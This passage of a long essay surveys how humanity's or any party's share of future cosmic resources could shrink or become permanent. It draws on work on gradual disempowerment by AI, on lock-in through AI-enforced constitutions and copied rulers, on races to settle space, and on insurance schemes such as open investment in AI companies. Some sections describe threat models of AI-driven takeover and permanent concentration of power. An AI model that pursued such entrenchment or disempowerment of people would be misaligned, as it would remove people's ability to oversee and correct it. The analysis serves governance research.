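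The 20% is a rough guess. It treats the future as safe from locusts if defence is easier than attack, and as lost to them if it isn't. But if defence is easier, whoever arrives first keeps what they find, so the fastest settlers would gain the most, and they may well be the ones who care least about anything besides expansion. The estimate also concerns the total value of the future, not the risk to any one party. Even if locusts took only a fifth of the universe, that fifth might include everything that a party with a small share owned.

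Other readers doubted the 80%. The most efficient structures for capturing a star's energy might be huge, flimsy and unable to dodge, which would make them hard to defend. Distance might also give little protection against some weapons. One possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The discussion included an estimate, based on second-hand reports from well-informed people, of about a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it. If one could, every share would last only as long as nobody anywhere wanted to destroy it.

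Carlsmith's remedy is to stop dangerous competitors from arising or growing too strong, perhaps by banning the creation of agents with locust-like values or by limiting reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. He finds the degree of control this would require frightening in itself. Such control would also make the distribution of power harder to change later, so measures that kept a small share from shrinking could also prevent a declining party from recovering.

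### When institutions stop needing people

A share can also shrink because its owner is no longer useful. Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If machines can do all of this better, these institutions can thrive even if people are badly off.

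A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes from taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it has much less reason to do so, or to let them vote. AI could also help that government influence what its citizens believe, so they might not organise to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues think companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of their money on changing laws and public opinion, and more favourable laws would bring them more profit. This could make it harder for people to use their political power to protect their economic position. A company or country that held back from replacing people would tend to fall behind those that didn't. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover, even if each system did what its owner wanted.

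If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a guaranteed share is least secure when people most need it, because people who have lost their influence over institutions depend on those same institutions to enforce the guarantee. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose access to so many resources that humanity died out.

Institutions can keep doing something long after the original reason has gone, which may weaken this argument. Many states look after people who will never work again, and some spend heavily on protecting wild animals. But the people who fund and staff those institutions, and who vote, want this support to continue. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people hold fewer and fewer of those roles.

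### Could people live like retirees?

Barnett, who also argues on moral grounds that human decline could be acceptable, replied to the paper that people can be secure without being useful. Retired people don't work but live on savings, investments and government support, and the law protects what they own. In an economy run by AI, people could likewise own land, businesses and shares, and spend the income on whatever they wanted.

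Another participant in the discussion asked what could make superintelligent machines obey such laws. Barnett answered that the rest of society could already easily kill you and take your possessions, yet you probably don't live in fear of this, because a legal system protects you even though you could never enforce it by yourself.

The other participant wasn't persuaded that people could bind minds far more capable than their own, because chimpanzees and dolphins could not have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

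The comparisons with retirees and chimpanzees are both imperfect. Retirees have children who vote, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human. But unlike chimpanzees, people would start with nearly all the property and with laws already in force. AI systems that owned property might want to uphold those laws to protect themselves, since a legal system that let them seize the weakest owners' assets might also let stronger AI systems seize theirs. That is a reason for hope, though powerful groups have often respected one another's property while taking land from outsiders.

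The participant also objected that AI systems will eventually own nearly everything if they earn a higher return on their capital than people do, even if everyone obeys the law. People may be able to avoid this by hiring AI systems to invest for them, or by buying a small piece of every company to earn the average return. Both options work only if the best investments are open to outsiders, and the first also requires that the AI systems serve their clients.

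Equal returns still aren't enough if people spend their income and AI systems reinvest theirs. Suppose that a person and an AI each have $1 million, that both earn 5% a year, and that the AI spends nothing. The outcome depends on how the person spends:

| The person's yearly spending | The person's wealth as a share of the AI's, after 100 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000, fixed | 21% | 20% |
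| 1% of wealth | about 38% | falls towards zero |
| $50,000, fixed | under 1% | falls towards zero |

Someone who spends $40,000 a year adds $10,000 to their savings in the first year and a little more each year after that. Their spending becomes a negligible part of their wealth, so they fall behind by a factor of five but no further. Someone who spends 1% of their wealth each year is better off at first but keeps falling behind forever. Someone who spends the full $50,000 never gets any richer. Modest wants can therefore protect a person's share as well as make a smaller one acceptable, provided the person starts with enough capital.

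Many people have hardly any capital. Property law would protect what they own, but that wouldn't be enough to live on once nobody needed their labour. They would depend on transfers from a government or from richer people, and Barnett's comparison with retirees includes government support. How secure that support would be depends on why a state would keep paying people it doesn't need, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise.

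### How a division could become permanent

Competition has so far threatened to change shares of influence. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that the main causes of such change may soon disappear. Leaders have always died, failed to pass on their exact values, and left behind institutions that drifted from their aims. New technology could remove all three limits.

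One way to make shares of influence last is to have AI enforce a constitution. MacAskill draws here on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A single country, company or alliance that dominated the world could train an AI to understand its constitution and want to enforce it, then give that AI authority over every military and police robot. It could store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they were still loyal. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution meant, rather than asking the Supreme Court.

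This does not require a single power to rule the world. Two countries could make a treaty and build their robots to obey it, as long as each could inspect the other's AI closely enough to be sure it would comply. Such a treaty could protect a small share if its holder were strong enough to get the treaty signed.

Death has also limited how long anyone could hold power. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army indefinitely. People who didn't want to live forever could design their successors to share their values, and rulers could design citizens who never wanted to rebel. Individuals might alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or a political party.

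These methods are especially important for shares because they fix values as well as property. The wilderness group's descendants could own 1% of the stars for a billion years and use them all for temples. The group would then have lost its share in the sense that matters to its founders, even though it kept the property. Forethought expects that whether values persist will matter much more than whether particular people or regimes do.

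### When the stars have owners

Expansion into space could make shares of influence permanent even if no one tries to. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets one first can hold it indefinitely. Owners might later trade or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

The method of allocation would then matter a great deal. If stars belonged to whoever claimed them first, most would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour the richest. Even a carefully designed scheme could make a mistake permanent. A guaranteed minimum of 0.1% would be easy to include at that point, since nobody would yet have to give up a star they owned.

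This could happen soon after the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought cites work suggesting that the Sun's total output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other reachable galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI, tiny robots to build an industrial base, and telescopes to receive later instructions from home. No such spacecraft exists, and nobody knows how hard it would be to build one that survived the journey.

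Forethought suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources beyond Earth, to keep options open. But delay favors parties whose share is growing, while those whose share is shrinking would rather divide the stars now. If people are losing ground to AI systems, spending a century carefully considering how to allocate the galaxies could leave them with a smaller share.

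### Will anything really last that long?

MacAskill expects history to become stable as inventions run out, forecasting improves and those in power face fewer rivals, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Most empires, religions and dynasties that tried to entrench themselves have failed, but he argues that a long period of change doesn't mean change will go on for ever.

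MacAskill also thinks rulers could make their position permanent even if they lacked the means at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to develop the means to stay in power for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment might therefore come well before any technology for permanent control exists.

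The argument is weaker if each step is less than certain. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each doubling of its time in power, its chance of getting from ten years to a billion, which takes about 27 doublings, is about 6%. To have a much better chance, it would have to become steadily harder to remove. MacAskill expects this because each period in power would bring better surveillance and planning, but that is a prediction about technology nobody has built.

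Competition may also continue inside any institution set up to end it. A world government would still have departments and officials with different aims. One that suppressed all dissent might grow incompetent, and the strictest governments of the past have not been the most powerful for long. Signals between galaxies take millions of years, so a central authority could not respond in time to a revolt in another galaxy and would have to rely on enforcers sent out with the first settlers.

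Even so, the early distribution could matter without becoming completely fixed. Living things have competed for hundreds of millions of years, yet we still carry many traits of our distant ancestors. An early advantage for one set of values could likewise leave traces for a very long time, although nobody could predict which traces would last. A larger share now would then still matter for the far future, but less than if every star system stayed with its first owner.

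MacAskill expects this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, so a party that lost influence this century might still have a lot left to compete for.

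A sceptic might reply that only extinction has effects we can be sure will last. But Forethought argues that even extinction would partly change who occupies our region of space, rather than whether anyone does. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He puts the chance that aliens would settle the region if all life on Earth died out at around 50%. Anyone who values human survival as highly as most longtermists do has to believe that a human civilisation would be better than its replacements. Someone who can make that comparison has less reason to call it hopeless to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

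*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an outside review of the series, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but doubts that many of the actions he proposes would have the intended effect. Both judgements could be correct, because a permanent division of the universe might be quite likely this century and still be very hard for any one group to steer.

### A minimum that lasts while the rest changes

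A constitution could make a small share permanent without freezing everything else by guaranteeing each party 0.1% and letting the parties compete, trade and change their minds about the remainder. The wilderness group could then lose nine percentage points, win some of them back, and never fall below 0.1%.

The guaranteed minimum needs an enforcer that is stronger than any party that might want to violate it and that will still be loyal in a billion years. Anyone able to build such an enforcer could also use it to make other things permanent. Forethought warns that the world might at first commit to only a few minimal moral norms, and that these could lead to a much more thorough lock-in. A group whose share had already fallen to 0.1% would have little say in the rest of the constitution, so it would do better to negotiate its guarantee while the others still needed its agreement.

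## How much risk and conflict a larger share is worth

A declining group can negotiate for a guaranteed minimum or fight to keep what it has. Even a group with good reason to mind its decline should consider what it might lose by resisting.

Suppose a party is sure of 10% of the 10<sup>22</sup> reachable star systems but can gamble them for 20%, getting nothing if it loses. On the linear curve, 20% is worth twice as much as 10%, so the party should accept up to a 50% chance of losing everything. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, 10% is worth 21 units and 20% is worth about 21.3, so the party should accept at most about a 1.4% chance (1 − 21/21.3) of losing everything.

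A declining party has more reason to take risks, because it will lose something even if it does nothing. Suppose its share will fall from 10% to 1% unless it fights and wins, and that it will be left with nothing if it fights and loses. With linear values, it should fight if its chance of defeat is below 90%. On the logarithmic curve, it should fight only if that chance is below 1 − 20/21, or about 4.8%.

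| Curve | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything, to go from 10% to 20% | The same, to keep 10% instead of falling to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | about 1.4% | about 4.8% |
| Bounded | one in 20 billion | about one in a billion |

So parties with linear values may tend to take risks, while those with satiable values will want insurance, and the two could trade. On the logarithmic curve, an even chance of a 20% share or nothing is worth only as much as a guaranteed 45 billion star systems, less than half a galaxy. A party with linear values would trade as many as 10<sup>21</sup> star systems for the same chance.

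The parties that end up with the largest shares are also likely to be risk-takers. If 1,024 equal parties kept betting all they had in pairs at even odds, one would own everything after ten rounds, and its values needn't be any better than the others'. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a lucky upstart could overtake even the richest and best-diversified investors.

The table assumes that if the party loses, somebody else gets the stars. If a fight kills everyone, the party also loses whatever good its rivals would have done. Suppose a party with linear values could double its share from 10% to 20% by risking human extinction. If everyone else's use of resources is worthless, it should accept up to a 50% risk. If others do half as much good per star, the future is worth 55 points out of 100 without the fight and 60 if the party wins, so the limit falls to about 8%. If others do 90% as much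 good, the limit is about 1%. The party also has to allow for the possibility that its own values are worse than its rivals'.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

People can agree on insurance more easily before they know who will need it. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that, with advanced AI, some of this ignorance is real, because nobody is sure who will build it, when, or where. Most people benefit less from extra wealth the more they already have, so most would benefit from a scheme that shared some of the gains.

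The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that power should stay fairly widely spread, at least enough that people keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. Inalienable rights are one way to ensure this.

Suppose that ten countries have equal chances of building the first superintelligence, and that the winner will take everything. They could agree in advance to split the universe equally. On the logarithmic curve, the agreement raises each country's expected value from 2.2 units (a one-in-ten chance of 22) to 21. On the linear curve, the agreement makes no difference, because a sure tenth is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of everything.

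Now suppose that one country pulls ahead and has a 40% chance of winning. It will no longer accept a tenth if it has linear values, but if its values follow the logarithmic curve, it should still sign unless its chance of winning is above about 95%. An early agreement is therefore most important when some of the likely leaders have linear values.

Some people have more reason than others to fear a reshuffle. Bostrom and colleagues compare two kinds. The first is like an ordinary lottery in which people who already have more hold more tickets. In the second, everybody's name goes into an urn and each person takes over the possessions of whoever they draw. The poor would gain on average from the second kind, at the expense of the rich. But people who want to help the poor usually want to reduce inequality rather than have a few of the poor change places with the rich.

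### When everyone resists

Shares add up to 100%, so not everyone can resist decline successfully. If ten parties each hold 10% and all try to get 20%, at most five can succeed. If they all use the same strategy and each spends a tenth of its resources on the struggle, they will probably keep equal shares of a total that is 10% smaller.

Because war destroys resources, even parties with linear values have a reason to negotiate. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything, and a war would destroy 10% of it and give the rest to the winner. If they agree that the odds are even, each expects 45% from a war and prefers to keep its 50%. But if each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, which can't be true of both, each expects 54% and prefers to fight. On the logarithmic curve, a party would need to be about 99% sure of winning to prefer war.

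Bostrom and colleagues leave out of their advice for policymakers any reason that would give two parties more cause to harm each other. As general advice, such a reason would encourage everyone to attack each other more, which nobody wants. An argument for resisting a decline in one's share of influence has the same problem if it gives every party a reason to fight for a larger share.

### Burning the cosmic commons

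A race for shares could also destroy much of what the racers want to divide. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who send out craft to colonize unclaimed sites, such as stars, and launch more craft from there. Nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed sites, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. If this goes on long enough and the settlers vary enough, those who move fastest will eventually dominate the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted.

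The model predicts enormous waste. A colony at the frontier may launch a vast number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If the danger per light year is constant, a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million that can travel twice as far at the same risk, so colonies will put a lot of resources into tougher craft. Even settlers who fall behind will mostly try to catch up rather than build a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

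Those trunks could be valuable. Hanson developed the model partly to explain how aliens might have passed our way and left so much starlight and matter unused, and he thinks slower settlers might come later to use what the first wave had left. The race would also end when the reachable galaxies ran out. Settlers who wanted to create happy lives could race as hard as everyone else and then use the last galaxies to create them, if they still wanted to.

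Sandberg (2018) doubts in *Space races* that racing would use up many resources. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, which gives natural selection plenty of time to work. A civilisation with mature technology could instead send probes straight to distant galaxies, and collisions with dust would limit their useful speed. Sandberg calculates that reaching this limit would take very few resources compared with the space that the probes could reach.

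Sandberg expects major waste if settlers lose contact before they have agreed on good rules. Conflict might push them to use their energy early instead of saving it for when the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. He says this could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. If he is right, a party with linear values should care far more about rules that let everyone wait safely than about doubling its share.

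Sandberg also finds that an open race doesn't divide space in proportion to power. If two groups start from the same place at the same time, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to all the same places and make them slightly faster. A group with 51% of the resources could therefore get everything. The poorer group's best hope is surprise or a mistake by its rival. In one example, a group with a fifth of the solar system's resources overtakes a group with the other four-fifths by first gathering material from nearby stars. If both reach the maximum safe speed, the outcome depends on chance, and sending more probes improves a group's odds.

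A small lead is far more valuable in an open race for space than it would be if everyone received territory in proportion to their power. Under a proportional division, a party that raised its share of power from 49% to 51% would gain two percentage points of territory. In an open race, the same increase could gain it the whole universe, so both sides would have reason to take huge risks to get ahead. An agreement to divide space in proportion to power would remove most of that incentive, even if it left every party's power unchanged.

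### When agreement could stop the race

There may be only a limited time in which to agree. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) places the crucial period at the start of competitive interstellar settlement. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, people there can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. This becomes harder once growth and innovation slow. When enough settlers with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, neither threats nor rewards from home can control them.

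Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. But rules made on Earth would require little compared with the resources they might save.

The downside could be much larger if the rules needed a powerful world government to enforce them. The government in MacAskill and Assadi's example removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable, so it does more harm than good. The risk would have to be above 5% for the government to be worth having. If the 1% risk came with a race that would destroy more than about 4% of the universe's resources, the government would be worth having to someone with linear values.

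Someone with satiable values might judge the bargain differently if the loss were only of resources. On the logarithmic curve, a party that lost 5% of its star systems would lose only about 0.1% of its value, which is small compared with a 1% risk of extinction. But the loss in the example comes from authoritarian control and from less cultural and moral diversity, so even people who need only one star could lose 5% of what makes their lives good.

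Bostrom and colleagues suggest keeping drastic measures available but using them only if cooperation would otherwise fail catastrophically. This would avoid setting up a world government that turned out to be unnecessary. But somebody would need enough power to impose the measures, and would have to leave that power unused the rest of the time.

### Delaying claims on space

MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. They also suggest adding reauthorisation clauses to major treaties, so that the first version doesn't automatically bind everyone for ever.

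Waiting puts very few galaxies out of reach, because the reachable region shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year. Sandberg points out that better technology can also make up for a late start. On a journey of a billion light years, a probe that flies faster by a billionth of the speed of light can leave about a year later and arrive at the same time.

However, delay hurts a party whose share is shrinking. If its share shrinks by 3% a year, it loses 150 million times as much from the shrinking share as from the receding galaxies. A party with linear values might therefore support a ban on launches only if everyone first agreed who would get what. But such an agreement would fix the division early, which the ban was meant to avoid.

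People with satiable values have less to worry about, as long as the ban leaves them enough resources nearby. Anyone who expects values to converge should welcome more time for reflection. Someone who thinks AI systems deserve a share might also want to wait, if those systems are likely to have more rights later.

A ban on launches would be hard to enforce because a probe that can copy itself needs to escape only once. Sandberg notes that the weaker side has the most to gain from an early, secret launch. The ban would need close inspection of launches while the economy around Earth was still strong enough to catch up with violators.

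### Giving easily satisfied views what they need

Both sides of the main disagreement can support a small guarantee for values that are easy to satisfy, because it takes very little from a party with linear values and hedges against moral error. Bostrom and colleagues add that it should appeal to anyone who wants, at a minimum, to "not be a complete jerk".

The terms of the guarantee affect how likely people are to fight. Suppose a party's share is about to fall from 10% to a guaranteed 0.1%. If it will keep the 0.1% even after starting and losing a war, it has little to lose by fighting. If starting a war forfeits the guarantee, a party on the logarithmic curve should fight only if its chance of defeat is below about 9.5%, while a party with linear values should fight if that chance is below 99%. This kind of guarantee therefore restrains satiable parties far more than linear ones.

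However, a serious drawback of forfeiture is that people would lose the guarantee because of wars their leaders started. It would be fairer to protect each person's minimum whatever their government did, and to penalise aggression by taking the government's other resources.

### Spreading power widely

MacAskill and Assadi also want to prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. Such dominance could arise quickly. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other military power without bloodshed, seize resources in space and stop anyone else from following. It might choose to hand power back, but everyone else would depend on that choice.

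For people with satiable values, a wide spread of power is good insurance. Linear values alone give no reason to prefer a sure tenth of the universe to a one-in-ten chance of all of it, but a wide spread also makes it easier to trade and to fund shared goods. Spreading power matters less to someone who is confident that whoever wins will come to the right values. Anyone who is only hopeful should still prefer many holders to one, since a single ruler could make any mistake permanent.

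Spreading power can also spread the means of destruction. Bostrom and colleagues worry that new technology could make a "doomsday device" cheap and easy to build. If a thousand independent groups could each build one, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of using it, the total risk would be about 1%, the same as in the world-government example. People could avoid some of this danger by sharing wealth and votes widely while keeping tight control of the most dangerous weapons.

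It's unclear whether people who settled far apart would live in peace. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. The philosopher Torres made the same case in an academic journal. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls Torres's picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking such fears too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. A temporary delay in settling space is easier to defend against this objection than a permanent ban.

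### Broad ownership of AI companies

People could also insure themselves by buying part of every company that might win. Suppose ten AI companies are equally promising and that one will end up with everything. An investor who buys 10% of one company has a 10% chance of getting a tenth of the universe. For the same money, the investor could buy 1% of each company and be sure of a hundredth. The two investments are equally good on the linear curve, but on the logarithmic curve the sure hundredth is worth 20 units and the gamble only 2.1.

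In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes letting people and governments worldwide invest in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes this would give rival countries less reason to race, since they could own part of whichever company wins. Powerful investors would also have a personal interest in defending everyone's property rights.

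Bostrom compares his model of global investment with a national project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so ownership of the national project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates the figure for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Global investment would be slightly more equal, and taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further. But both figures are extremely high, and a national project that chose to share its profits abroad could spread the benefits more equally than this comparison suggests.

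Owning stock doesn't necessarily bring influence. One version of the proposal has three classes of stock, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone might be able to buy the first class, while citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI could buy the other two, and key founders might hold the third. An investor with only the first class could grow rich and still have almost no say in what the company's AI did. That might satisfy someone who wants a comfortable life, but not someone who minds losing influence over the future. Bostrom says both the profits and the votes should be widely spread.

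Bostrom presents the model as an option for comparison and doesn't claim very high conviction in it. He argues that it is close to how AI companies already work, so governments could adopt it more quickly than they could set up a new international body. The model depends on governments keeping their promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom would make that promise harder to break by writing it into treaties and placing data centres in several countries, but a government might still break it if it expected superintelligence to give it control of the world.

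People in poor countries could buy very few shares themselves. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf and let them vote on how to use the influence. These organisations would need to find the money before the shares became too expensive.
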